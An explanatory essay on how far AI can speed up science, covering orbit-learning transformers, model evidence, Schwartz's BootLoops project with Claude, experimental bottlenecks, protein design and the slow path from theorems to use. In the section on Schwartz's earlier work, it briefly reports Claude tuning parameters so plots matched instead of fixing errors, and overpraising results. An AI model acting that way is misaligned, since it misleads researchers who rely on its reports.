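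The true force of gravity is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. When the researchers ran symbolic regression on the transformer's answers, they got a different nonsensical formula for each sample of solar systems. They concluded that the transformer had learned shortcuts for continuing the orbits it was shown, rather than one law that applied to all of them.

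A model can predict a planet's orbit without using forces, since the planet follows almost the same ellipse each time. Given enough past positions, the model can work out the ellipse and use it to predict later positions, much as Kepler did. Nothing in its training rewards it for also learning the forces that produce the orbit.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues replied to the study in *From Kepler to Newton* (2026). Their transformer learned to fit ellipses when they represented positions more smoothly and added some noise during training. When they also limited its memory to the most recent positions, it developed an internal representation of Newton's forces.

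A short memory helps because a model given only the last few positions of a planet can't determine the whole ellipse, so it needs to estimate the planet's acceleration to predict the next position. Acceleration is force divided by mass, and it can be calculated from a few positions. For example, a falling ball drops 4.9 metres in the first second and 14.7 metres in the next, and the difference, 9.8 metres, gives its acceleration.

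The reply shows that transformers can learn forces, so the original failure wasn't due to an inherent limit of the technology. But it only partly answers the objection. The researchers chose a short memory because they knew that a planet's next move depends on its present position and velocity, not on where it was a year ago. Someone studying a poorly understood disease may not know which assumption would help.

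How much a missing law matters depends on what the model is for. An astronomer who only needs next month's position of Mars can use the transformer as it is. Someone planning a spacecraft's route needs the forces, because the spacecraft will fire its engines and leave any ellipse it was on. Cranmer's more extreme example is Albert Einstein's equations of 1915, which implied black holes. No physicist had black holes in mind at the time, and astronomers later found evidence for them. In early 2025 Cranmer thought that this kind of extrapolation was "just out of the question" for machine learning.

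### Rival models that fit the same data

Sometimes no amount of cleverness can find the right model, because the data fit several equally well. Early in an epidemic almost everyone is susceptible, so S is close to 1 and the second equation of the SIR model becomes dI/dt = (β − γ)I. The case counts then depend only on the difference between β and γ. Two quite different diseases can produce the same curve:

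| | Disease A | Disease B |
|---|---|---|
| Infection rate β (per day) | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Recovery rate γ (per day) | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Early growth, β − γ (per day) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| People infected by a typical case, β/γ | 2 | 3.5 |
| Share to vaccinate, 1 − γ/β | 50% | 71% |

In both cases the number of infected people doubles about every 2.8 days. A health ministry that assumed it had disease A would vaccinate half the population, but if it really had disease B, the outbreak would keep growing. More case counts from the same early weeks wouldn't help tell the two apart. Doctors could do so by following a few dozen patients to see how long they stay infectious, which on average is 1/γ days, or 4 days for disease A and 10 for disease B.

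The same problem occurs in much larger models. In 2004, Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder published simulations of more than 20 million versions of a small nerve circuit that controls a crustacean's stomach. Hundreds of thousands of versions, with widely varying settings, produced a rhythm like the real animal's. Researchers therefore can't tell from a recording of the rhythm alone how strong each connection is in a particular animal, although they could find out by blocking one connection and seeing what changes.

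When competing models differ in how well they explain the data, statisticians often compare them by their evidence. A model's evidence is the probability it gave to the data before anyone saw them, averaged over all the settings the model allows. *BootLoops* (Schwartz, 2026) illustrates this with a coin that lands heads eight times in ten tosses. If the coin is fair, the probability of the exact sequence of tosses is 1/1024. If the coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely beforehand, the probability is 1/495. The ratio, called the Bayes factor, is about 2.1 in favour of a biased coin. By a common convention, a Bayes factor below about three is "not worth more than a bare mention".

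The evidence penalises flexible models automatically, much as symbolic regression penalises long formulas. If the coin had landed heads five times in ten, the biased model could have fitted that too, with a bias of 1/2. But because it also allows for every other result, it gives this one a lower probability, and the Bayes factor is 2.7 in favour of a fair coin. More data can make the evidence for one model overwhelming. For 80 heads in 100 tosses, the same proportion as eight in ten, the Bayes factor is about 23 million in favour of bias.

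For complicated models, the evidence is hard to compute, so researchers usually estimate it by random sampling. Guillot's faster method agreed with the standard one to within a factor of about 1.2 to 1.5. That is accurate enough when one model is strongly favoured, but a difference of that size could change which model is favoured in a case as close as the ten coin tosses.

Evidence can only rank the models that somebody has proposed, so it can mislead when the right model isn't among them. By the 1840s, Uranus had drifted from its predicted path, and either an unseen planet or a fault in Newton's law of gravity could explain the drift. Urbain Le Verrier calculated where such a planet would have to be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune close to that position. He later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, but Vulcan doesn't exist.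 This time Newton's law was at fault, and nobody had proposed the right model until Einstein did in 1915.

In each case, a new kind of observation settled the question. An AI could help by working out where two models disagree most, so that scientists know what to measure next, but someone still has to make the measurement. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes each test in biomedicine as "slow, costly, and partially informative".

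### Carrying methods from physics to ecology and genetics

An AI can also improve scientific models by bringing in existing mathematics from another field. Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, tried this on a large scale in the summer of 2026. Working with Claude, he built BootLoops, a collection of programs for exact calculation that a language model can run and extend. The project is his own, though Anthropic funded it and he has been a visiting researcher there.

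The collection began with Feynman integrals, which physicists use to calculate how particles scatter. A single problem can involve millions of these integrals, so physicists have developed ways to calculate them all from a small set. For many models of counted data, the evidence is an integral of the same type. In the coin example, the numbers of heads and tails correspond to the powers of certain factors in a Feynman integral. Schwartz reports that programs written for particle physics worked on such integrals unchanged. Claude wrote most of the collection, but ordinary programs calculate every number, so the results don't depend on the language model's arithmetic.

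One use is working out how species are related. Biologists compare possible family trees by the evidence for each, which they have estimated by random sampling for about thirty years. For four or five species and the simplest models of how DNA changes, BootLoops calculates the evidence as an exact fraction. This means it can prove that two trees are exactly tied, whereas an estimate could only show that they are close. Biologists would need more DNA data to break such a tie, because more computing wouldn't help.

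Population geneticists infer how harmful or helpful mutations are by counting how many variants appear on one, two or more of the chromosomes in a sample. When selection is strong and the sample is large, rounding error prevents ordinary computer arithmetic from evaluating the standard theory accurately. BootLoops does the calculation in exact fractions, and geneticists can use the results to check where their existing programs become unreliable.

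Schwartz uses a well-known sequence to show how bad rounding errors can get. It starts with 2 and −4, and each later term is 111 − 1130/x + 3000/(xy), where x is the previous term and y is the one before it. The sequence approaches 6, and its hundredth step is about 6.00000002, but an ordinary program gives 100 without warning. A rounding error grows about seventeenfold at each step, so an error in the sixteenth digit becomes roughly as large as the answer after about 13 steps. BootLoops can use a technique from numerical analysis to attach a guaranteed margin of error to every number, and it reports when no digit of an answer can be trusted.

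The ecology project tested Stephen Hubbell's neutral theory, which treats every tree as equal, whatever its species, and explains the mix of species in a forest by chance births, deaths and arrivals. In the simplest version, a species with 400 trees would typically gain or lose about 28 in the time it takes the forest to replace itself once. In 2005 Rampal Etienne published a formula for the probability of an observed set of species counts under the theory. According to *The Grind Makes the Scientist* (Zinner, 2026), the formula was too demanding to compute for large forests.

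Schwartz asked Claude to look for problems outside physics that the programs could solve, and Claude came across Etienne's formula. They applied the formula to a forest on Barro Colorado Island in Panama, where researchers have mapped every woody stem more than a centimetre thick on a 50-hectare plot. They found that the mix of species changes 4.5 times faster than neutral theory allows.

Schwartz was excited and took the result to James O'Dwyer, an expert on neutral theory. O'Dwyer admired the calculation but said it would probably "be met with a shrug by many ecologists", because they already knew that chance alone was too slow to explain the changes, and the calculation only made this more precise. He suggested subtracting the neutral prediction from the data and studying what was left, which might reveal the effects of competition and differences between species. Le Verrier had found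 Neptune in a similar way, by studying the part of Uranus's motion that the known planets didn't explain.

This happened repeatedly. *Claude-shaped science* (Schwartz, 2026) describes connections that were often technically correct but scientifically unremarkable until experts redirected the work. Zinner adds that Claude favoured old, heavily cited debates. That is understandable, because Claude learns from published text, and old debates take up a lot of it even if most researchers have moved on. The questions that ecologists now find interesting may be mostly in their conversations and unfinished drafts.

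*Resolving non-neutrality across scales in a hyperdiverse tropical forest* (2026) uses eight censuses of the same forest plot to examine how coarse a description has to be before ecologists can treat the trees as interchangeable. A neutral model could be good enough for the forest as a whole but wrong about any small patch.

BootLoops is fairly strong evidence that AI can apply mathematical methods from one field to another, which few people know enough about both fields to do themselves. Schwartz says that no individual part of the methods is new, and that their value comes from combining existing knowledge from different fields. The evidence that other fields will benefit is weaker. He produced 36 manuscripts in 18 fields in three months, but he says all are still being explored and verified.

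Checking them will be slow, because Schwartz can't do most of it himself. *Vibe physics* describes an earlier project in which Claude helped him write a physics paper in two weeks instead of the usual year. It took more than 110 drafts, and he found his own expertise essential for judging whether the work was accurate. At one point, he caught Claude adjusting parameters to make its plots match instead of looking for the errors, because he knew the physics. When Claude calls a physics result fantastic, he can tell whether it is, and often it isn't. For a result about forests or chromosomes, he has to ask someone like O'Dwyer.

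## How far experiments limit the speed of science

An AI can propose a dozen models of an epidemic in an afternoon, but someone still has to follow real patients to find out which is right. The astrophysicist Adam Frank argues that this is why AI's success in mathematics has limited implications for the rest of science. He compares mathematics to chess, because formal rules govern every step of both, and says it naturally suits machines that are good at applying such rules. The other sciences deal with a "very messy physical world", and they advance when people act on it and observe the results. He adds that even Albert Einstein's theories depended on other people spending years getting usable data from unreliable apparatus.

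Frank's argument combines three claims, any one of which could be true without the others. Tests take time, however fast the theorist works. The data that a theorist needs often don't exist yet, and AI can't anticipate what a new experiment will find. Scientists usually have to see that something exists before they can ask about it, since nobody could derive mountains, living things or societies from axioms.

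### The arithmetic of a partial speed-up

Suppose experiments take up a share p of a project, and AI makes everything else k times faster. The whole project then becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (p + (1 − p)/k)

The time experiments take limits how much AI can speed up a research project. This limit is an example of Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, who made the same argument about computers in 1967. A 100-day project might have 70 days of experiments and 30 days of reading, analysis and writing. If AI did the 30 days of work in three, the project would take 73 days, making it about 1.37 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast AI would leave the 70 days of experiments, so the project could be at most about 1.43 times as fast.

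| Change to the project | Days of experiments | Days of other work | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 30 | 1 |
| Other work becomes ten times faster | 70 | 3 | 1.4 |
| The project also needs only half the experiments | 35 | 3 | 2.6 |
| The project also needs only a fifth of the experiments | 14 | 3 | 5.9 |

AI can therefore do far more for a project like this by improving the experiments than by speeding up the work around them.

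The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another. In a laboratory with several projects and equipment that already runs day and night, faster analysis wouldn't produce more experiments, and untested ideas would pile up.

### Where scientists use AI

Many scientists report a growing backlog of untested ideas. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 researchers in the US and UK for *AI in Science*. On average, they said AI saves them almost seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about a quarter said it had shrunk. And 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage, such as experiments or data collection. Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the researchers came from online panels, which may have attracted unusually keen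 users of AI.

A growing backlog could mean that AI supplies good ideas faster than laboratories can test them, or just that it makes mediocre ideas easy to produce. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Codreanu says the study didn't measure the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspects that many are worth considering. Researchers also lose some of the time AI saves them to checking its output. Of those who save time, 46% spend more than a quarter of it on checking, which is over an hour and three-quarters for someone who saves seven hours.

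Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers what researchers do with AI instead of what they say about it. The company's economists had a language model sort 207,049 research sessions from August and September 2026 by field and task, then compared the totals with estimates of how researchers divide their time. *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, gives these shares for three of the eight kinds of work:

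| Kind of work | Research time | Claude sessions | Sessions with Claude Code, the programming agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering data | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Analysing data | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |

Relative to the time the work takes, scientists use Claude least for gathering data, particularly clinical and biochemical data that someone has to collect physically. This supports Frank's point about missing data. The comparison is rough, because one session might save a week of work and another ten minutes. The language model also made mistakes, identifying the right field in 83% of 5,000 artificial transcripts and the right task in 69%.

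The economists also modelled how much more research the same budget could buy. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), a news report on the study, gives the results. If everyone adopted AI with its current abilities, output would rise 2.02 times in statistics, 1.96 times in computer science and 1.41 times in chemistry. If AI could do all the non-physical work, output would rise 15 to 16 times in some fields, but only three to four times in biology, chemistry and materials science, where physical work takes about 40% of researchers' time. These are scenarios, not forecasts, and they don't fully include the cost of equipment and materials.

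Amdahl's law gives a rough check on these numbers. According to 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告：全球科研产出或拉爆16倍* (2026), a Chinese news report, the study estimates that current AI could take over 27% to 52% of the hours in a new piece of research. Removing 27% of the hours gives a speed-up of 1.37, and removing 52% gives 2.08, close to the study's figures for chemistry and statistics. But if 40% of the hours are physical and AI does everything else instantly, the speed-up is only 2.5. The estimate of three to four must therefore rest on further assumptions, perhaps about how laboratories would spend the money they saved.

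An experiment on social scientists provides better evidence about actual output. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports that the company recruited researchers who hadn't yet adopted coding agents and gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two months of free access to Claude Code. Over the next six months, this group began 14% more empirical projects than the researchers without free access, but didn't submit or post more papers. Social science papers often take longer than six months, so some may still appear. Few of these researchers depend on a laboratory, though, so experiments are probably not the only thing that delays results.

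### Testing what AI designs

Many medicines work by attaching to a protein in the body. Protein engineers have typically needed weeks or months to design a binder, a small protein that sticks to a chosen target. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports a test in which two Claude models designed binders for 15 targets with no scientific guidance after the first prompt. Claude decided where on each target a binder should attach, used existing specialist programs to generate designs, and screened the designs by computer. Two outside companies then made and tested the proteins.

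Of the 1,320 designs, 354 bound to their targets, and Claude had at least one success for 14 of the 15 targets. Depending on the model and set-up, between 23% and 35% of the designs worked, compared with 10% to 15% in a typical project. In a public competition for one of the targets, RBX1, 3.7% of the entries bound, compared with 40% of Claude's designs in its best set-up. At those rates, a laboratory would need to test 2.5 designs on average to find one binder, instead of 27. Claude therefore reduced the number of experiments needed as well as the time spent on design.

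The lab tests still produced surprises. None of the 90 designs for maltose-binding protein worked, probably because its smooth surface gives binders little to attach to. Mythos Preview, the stronger model overall, failed on an important inflammation protein for which Opus 4.8 found several binders, and Anthropic doesn't know why. The company left out a sixteenth target because that protein clumped together and made the results inconclusive.

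Claude took 48 hours to design binders for a batch of targets, but the laboratory tests still took weeks. If design used to take six weeks and testing still takes four, the project would now take about 30 days instead of 70, which is 2.3 times faster.

Some laboratory delays are periods when no one is working on the sample. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the raw data from a contract laboratory's routine check of a chemical sample. Claude finished both parts of the analysis within 23 minutes and calculated a purity of 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%. The laboratory's own report arrived four days after the first measurement, although its records for one of the two types of spectra show only about two minutes of hands-on work per spectrum. AI could remove most of a delay like that without making any experiment faster.

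It can do much less about clinical trials. A protein that binds is only the first step towards a drug, and rentosertib, a treatment for lung scarring that Insilico Medicine found with AI, is much further along. The company announced in *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3...* (2026) that the first patient in its Phase 3 trial had received the drug on 9 September. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well. Insilico has said that it took about 18 months to get from choosing a biological target to a candidate drug, so even an AI that did that work instantly would bring such a drug to patients only about 18 months sooner. The trial has to last long enough to show whether the drug slows the scarring, and faster computers can't shorten that time.

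### Choosing better experiments

If experiments are slow, it becomes more important to choose the right ones. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that AI can compare past results with competing hypotheses on a scale no single researcher could match, and so improve the design of the next test. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) expresses the choice as a formula. The AI should pick the experiment with the highest value of

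expected usefulness + η × information gained − λ × cost − κ × risk

The weights η, λ and κ set how much information, cost and risk matter. The information gained is how much the experiment should reduce uncertainty about which hypothesis is true.

Diseases A and B from the epidemic example produce the same early curve of cases, but patients stay infectious for an average of 4 days with A and 10 days with B. Counting cases for another week would be cheap but would give almost no information about which disease is spreading. A health ministry could instead follow 30 patients for a week. If patients recover at a constant daily rate, about five should still be infectious at the end with disease A, and about 15 with disease B. A rule that picks B when at least ten are still infectious would be right about 97% of the time, though the study would still take a week.

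*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews laboratories that use AI to choose experiments and explains two ways to measure the benefit. The acceleration factor is the number of experiments a reference strategy needs divided by the number the algorithm needs. If random choice takes 60 experiments to find a good material and the algorithm takes 12, the factor is five. The enhancement factor measures how much better the algorithm's results are. The paper concludes that the algorithms help with a wide range of materials problems. An acceleration factor of five would cut the 100-day project's 70 days of experiments to 14, as in the last row of the table above. But random choice is a weak baseline, and an algorithm that easily beats it may save an experienced chemist much less time.

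Frank accepts that AI can help design experiments, but he objects that it can't foresee what new ones will reveal. The formula has the same limitation. It calculates an experiment's value from the results that known hypotheses predict, so it can't include the value of a result that none of them predicts.

### Replacing experiments with simulations

Codreanu told Gamble that computational fields can complete the whole cycle from hypothesis to test on a computer, although they still need computing power and good data. In other fields, a simulation can replace an experiment only as far as earlier experiments have shown how the real thing behaves. AlphaFold, for instance, relied on decades of laboratory measurements. Hall points out that larger, more complex experiments need more complex simulations, and that the data to train those simulations are hard to find.

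The protein project is a good test of how far simulation can replace experiments, because biologists have unusually good programs for predicting protein structure. Claude used these programs to screen its designs and sent only the most promising to the laboratory, which saved many tests. Even so, 73% of the designs it sent failed to bind, and it took laboratory tests to identify the 27% that bound.

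### Automated laboratories

Another way to speed up experiments is to have robots run them. In the "self-driving" laboratory King describes, software records what is known, chooses an experiment and turns it into instructions for the robots. The robots carry it out, and the software analyses the data, updates the hypotheses and starts again.

In *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (2026), Sisson describes the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, where robots mix powders, bake them and examine the products with X-rays all night. The lab completes this cycle about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. If it could speed up the 70 days of experiments in the 100-day project by as much, and AI made the other work ten times faster, the project would take less than four days.

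People still decide what the A-Lab investigates, and when a rack jams or a sample spills, a graduate student may have to log in from home to fix it. In 2023 the A-Lab's scientists reported in *Nature* that it had made dozens of new materials in days. Other researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, which led to a correction. The robots had sped up the production of samples, but not the work of identifying them.

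Few experiments suit automation so far. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automated laboratories can mostly handle "some chemistry experiments" and that animal studies are much harder. Robots can run a thousand tests at once, which helps someone comparing a thousand compounds but doesn't shorten a test that takes a year.

Setting up the equipment should become easier. Connecting a laboratory's devices usually takes weeks or months because most of them can't exchange data. Anthropic's *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* (2026) introduces a common system that reduces this to hours or minutes and lets AI agents run microscopes, robotic arms and other instruments together. The agents can sometimes recover from hardware faults on their own. Reliability matters more when agents run equipment than when they write, because a wrong command can damage equipment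 or waste scarce materials, as King notes. *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize* (2026) warns that an agent that does well on a standard set of microscope tasks may not do well on new ones.

### Learning from slow and noisy results

To automate discovery, an AI connected to robots must also learn from the results of its experiments. In biomedicine, according to Zitnik and her colleagues, an AI would need to pursue a line of reasoning for days or months, check its hypotheses with both computer tools and real experiments, and learn from results that are few, late and unreliable. They say that laboratories have confirmed findings from several AI systems, but that evidence of AI completing the full cycle, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, is still often anecdotal.

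Suppose one in ten of an AI's hypotheses is true, and a laboratory test supports 80% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones. After one positive result, the chance that a hypothesis is true is 47%. A second independent positive result raises it to 88%, and a third to 98%. If each test takes a month, the AI waits three months for an answer that is still less certain than the result of a single run of a proof checker. AlphaProof could learn from millions of automatic checks, while a biology AI that learned only from monthly tests would get 12 results a year for each experiment it could run at once.

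In the plan Zitnik and her colleagues propose, scientists still choose the experiments. AI keeps comparing hypotheses with new results and records which hypothesis led to which experiment.

### Noticing what to study

Frank also claims that today's AI lacks the understanding of the world needed to notice what science should explain. He says only that most things have to be seen before they are explained, and Neptune and black holes are among the well-known exceptions. Scientists have also collected large amounts of data that nobody has fully examined, so an AI might notice something new without new experiments.

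Anthropic announced an apparent example in September 2026. About 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. One agent would have needed more than two years to work the same total hours. But by early October nobody knew what the enzyme system did, and finding out will probably take laboratory work.

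Biologists also dispute how independently Claude found it. CNN reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that his team there had shared with Claude. Anthropic told The New York Times, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't read them. Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. If he is right, they already knew roughly where Claude should look.

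In everyday research, scientists rarely use AI to find problems. The 528 researchers Anthropic surveyed ranked generating ideas and hypotheses as the most important activity for new discoveries, but it accounted for only 4.2% of Claude sessions and 2.1% of Claude Code sessions. A short conversation can produce an important idea, so the low share doesn't prove that AI contributes little. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Scientists exploring a new direction often asked it what to investigate. Once they were working on a specific question, they usually supplied their own idea and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it.

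AI may also influence which problems scientists choose. Most respondents in the survey by Codreanu and colleagues said AI had broadened research agendas and increased ambition, but about half said it encouraged safer projects in their own work. Schwartz had a similar experience with the connections between fields that Claude first proposed.

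## How long new theorems take to become useful

Proving a theorem doesn't require slow experiments on patients or chemical samples. The delay comes afterwards, while people work out what the theorem is useful for and whether it improves on the methods they already use.

### Early verdicts on the October results

Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for OpenAI's October results, but he thinks anyone who keeps raising this misunderstands how mathematics eventually advances science and technology. His example shows how little a striking theorem can change at first. The Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, is essential to MRI scanners and mobile phones. The standard algorithm for it, which dates from the 1960s, needs about n log n steps for n measurements. One of the October papers reduces this to about n(log n)^0.9999999999999 steps, "give or take some 9's". For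 a billion measurements, the old algorithm takes about 30 billion steps, and the new one would save about a hundredth of one step if both formulas were exact.

Leech and colleagues rate the practicality of October's zeta-function result as "none". They note that it removes chance from some algorithms, but the versions that rely on chance are already fast. For example, a computer making an encryption key needs large primes, and it usually tests each candidate against randomly chosen numbers. Each round wrongly passes a non-prime at most a quarter of the time, so after 40 rounds the risk is below 10⁻²⁴. The generalized Riemann hypothesis, proved in November, guarantees that a version without chance also works, but for a 300-digit prime it may have to try about a million numbers instead of 40. Few website owners would pay for 25,000 times as much computing to remove such a small risk.

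Most mathematicians already believe the Riemann hypothesis, and programmers can write software that relies on it. A proof would not make that software work any better. Proving a conjecture that people already expect to be true gives them certainty but seldom lets them do anything new.

Some theorems are useful because they show when to stop looking for a better method. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a fast algorithm can approximate the best answer to a hard problem. One such problem is to split a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A standard technique guarantees at least 87.8% of the maximum number of links. The conjecture implies that no fast algorithm can guarantee more, unless computer scientists are badly wrong about which problems are hard. The proof gives a company that uses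 this technique a good reason not to spend money looking for a better guarantee, but it doesn't change the company's software.

### What the matrix multiplication result changes

Theorems about matrix multiplication look more likely to become useful quickly, because matrix multiplication accounts for most of the computing in modern AI. A matrix is a table of numbers, and multiplying two n × n matrices in the ordinary way takes about n³ multiplications. According to Quanta Magazine (2021), Volker Strassen set out in 1969 to prove that multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices requires eight multiplications, and found a way to do it with seven.

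The saving grows with matrix size because the same trick works when the four entries of each matrix are matrices. A matrix with 1,024 rows can be halved ten times, so Strassen's method needs 7¹⁰ multiplications, or about 282 million, instead of 8¹⁰, or about 1.07 billion. For large matrices with n rows, the total grows roughly as n^2.81. Mathematicians call the lowest achievable power the exponent of matrix multiplication. Decades of work had brought the best known upper bound down to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2.

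OpenAI proved on 2 October that the exponent is at most 9/4, or 2.25, and on 24 November that it is exactly 9/4. If the new method needed n^2.25 operations and Strassen's needed n^2.81, the new method would need about 170 times fewer for matrices with 10,000 rows. But the exponent describes only how the number of operations grows with n. The actual number is a constant multiplied by a power of n, and the constant can be enormous.

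If the new method's constant is C times Strassen's, the two methods take equally long when C = n^0.557, where 0.557 is the difference between their exponents.

| C | Rows at which the new method starts to win |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 60 |
| 1,000 | about 240,000 |
| 1 million | about 58 billion |
| 1 billion | about 14 million billion |

These values of C are only illustrations, but one matrix with 58 billion rows, stored at the usual eight bytes per entry, would fill 27 billion one-terabyte drives.

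OpenAI's October proof didn't contain an algorithm, and *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) quotes the company's paper as giving "no competitive finite matrix size". *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gives an explicit algorithm, which Pass calls "galactic" because its constants are enormous. Like Strassen's algorithm, it cuts each matrix into a grid of blocks and multiplies fewer pairs of blocks than the ordinary method does. Strassen's grid is two blocks wide, but a rough calculation from Pass's formulas suggests that his must be more than 10²⁰⁰ blocks wide before his algorithm's exponent drops below Strassen's. For comparison, the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Pass was aiming for a simple proof, so a version designed for small matrices might do much better, but its grid would have to be vastly smaller to be useful.

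The November result also limits future methods. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains that any algorithm of the standard algebraic kind needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. For matrices with 10,000 rows, that minimum is 500 million, one two-thousandth of the trillion that the ordinary method uses. Maier concludes that the result wouldn't change practical computing.

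Programmers can still make matrix multiplication much faster by other means. GeekRadar's *How four-bit math beat native double precision* (2026) reports that researchers at ETH Zurich multiplied large matrices on an NVIDIA B300 chip up to 83 times as fast as the chip's own high-precision routine. Their method replaces each high-precision multiplication with dozens of four-bit ones, but it is faster because the chip has special hardware for multiplying four-bit numbers.

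The method replaces a large number with its remainders after division by several small ones. Dividing 4 by 3, 5 and 7 leaves 1, 4 and 4, and dividing 5 by them leaves 2, 0 and 5. Multiplying the remainders in pairs gives 2, 0 and 20, and 20 leaves 6 when divided by 7. The only number below 105 with remainders 2, 0 and 6 is 20, which is 4 × 5. GeekRadar uses the example of 23, whose remainders are 2, 3 and 2. The puzzle of finding a number with those remainders appears, with the same answer, in a Chinese textbook that is at least 1,500 years old.

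### A crossover point for 3-SAT

For another result from October, someone has calculated when the new algorithm would start to outperform existing ones. In the problem 3-SAT, a computer must decide whether a list of conditions can all hold at once, where each condition has the form "at least one of these three statements is true". Engineers check chip designs with programs that solve problems of this kind. Computer scientists had widely assumed that the time needed grows exponentially with the number of variables (the Exponential Time Hypothesis), but papers from Anthropic and OpenAI refuted this in October.

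According to both papers, their algorithms aren't meant to be run. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) calculates how large a problem must be for Anthropic's algorithm to beat the best existing one. For counting all the solutions when there are as many conditions as variables, the original algorithm does so only above about 2³³⁸⁵⁸ conditions. Working with Claude, Majdoddin reduced that to about 2⁴²⁰, or roughly 10¹²⁶. For 3-SAT in general, his estimate is still 2 to the power of 8.6 billion.

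Majdoddin also found that, however well its constants were tuned, any algorithm built on the same plan could beat competing algorithms on general 3-SAT only for instances with more than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. A practical algorithm would therefore need a new idea. The result affects theorists much sooner, because many of them had proved other problems hard by assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and those proofs no longer establish that the problems are hard.

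### From papers to patents

To measure how far ordinary research is from practical use, Jones and Ahmadpoor (2017), in *The Dual Frontier*, traced citations through 4.8 million US patents and 32 million papers. A paper that a patent cites is one step from invention. A paper that no patent cites directly, but that a one-step paper cites, is two steps away, and so on. According to Kellogg Insight, 80% of papers with at least one citation connect to a later patent in this way. The connected papers are typically two to four steps from a patent, and mathematics is among the most distant fields.

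A chain of several citations from a patent to a paper is weak evidence that the invention needed the paper. If each paper cites 20 others, a patent that cites one paper can lead to as many as 160,000 papers four steps further back. But citations also miss much of the influence of mathematics. Engineers rarely cite the source of a theorem they learned from a textbook, and nobody can patent a theorem in itself. Jones and Ahmadpoor also found that papers and patents at the boundary had unusually high impact within their own fields, so work close to an application isn't necessarily shallow.

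### Two long delays

The best-known example of a long delay is public-key encryption, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. In 1763 Leonhard Euler published a theorem about remainders. For a whole number n, φ is how many of the numbers below n share no factor with it except 1. If a also shares no such factor with n, then a raised to the power φ leaves remainder 1 when divided by n. For n = 33, φ is 20.

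Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman turned this into an encryption system, RSA, in 1977. In a toy version, the public key is 33 and 3, and the private key is 7, chosen because 3 × 7 is one more than 20. To send the number 4, someone computes 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The receiver raises 31 to the power 7, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. To find the private key, a thief would have to split the first number in the public key into its prime factors. This is easy for 33, but no known method can do it on today's computers for the 600-digit numbers in real keys.

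That is a gap of 214 years, but for most of it nobody was looking for such a system. As late as 1940, G. H. Hardy wrote in *A Mathematician's Apology* that no one had found a military use for number theory. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key encryption in 1976, once computers had created a need for it. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman found the mathematics to make it work within about a year.

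The CT scanner had a different kind of delay. In 1917 Johann Radon showed how to reconstruct an object from measurements along straight lines through it. The physicist Allan Cormack needed this to make images from X-rays, but he didn't know about Radon's paper, so he solved the problem himself and published the solution in 1963. Doctors scanned the first patient in 1971, 54 years after Radon's paper. Some of that time was spent waiting for computers, but Cormack could have saved years of work if someone had shown him the paper.

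Theorems can also become useful quickly when researchers prove them for a known purpose. In 2009, Erdal Arıkan published polar codes, a way of sending data reliably over a noisy channel, and in 2016 the telecommunications industry chose them for part of the 5G standard. All three histories are successes, but most theorems are never used outside mathematics, and there are no similar histories of how long those have gone unused.

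### Whether AI shortens the delay

An AI that had read Radon's paper could have told Cormack about it in minutes. It could have done much less to shorten the two-century wait before RSA, when there were no computers to protect. AI should therefore speed up matching theorems to problems, but it can't remove the wait for the problem to arise or for the hardware to exist.

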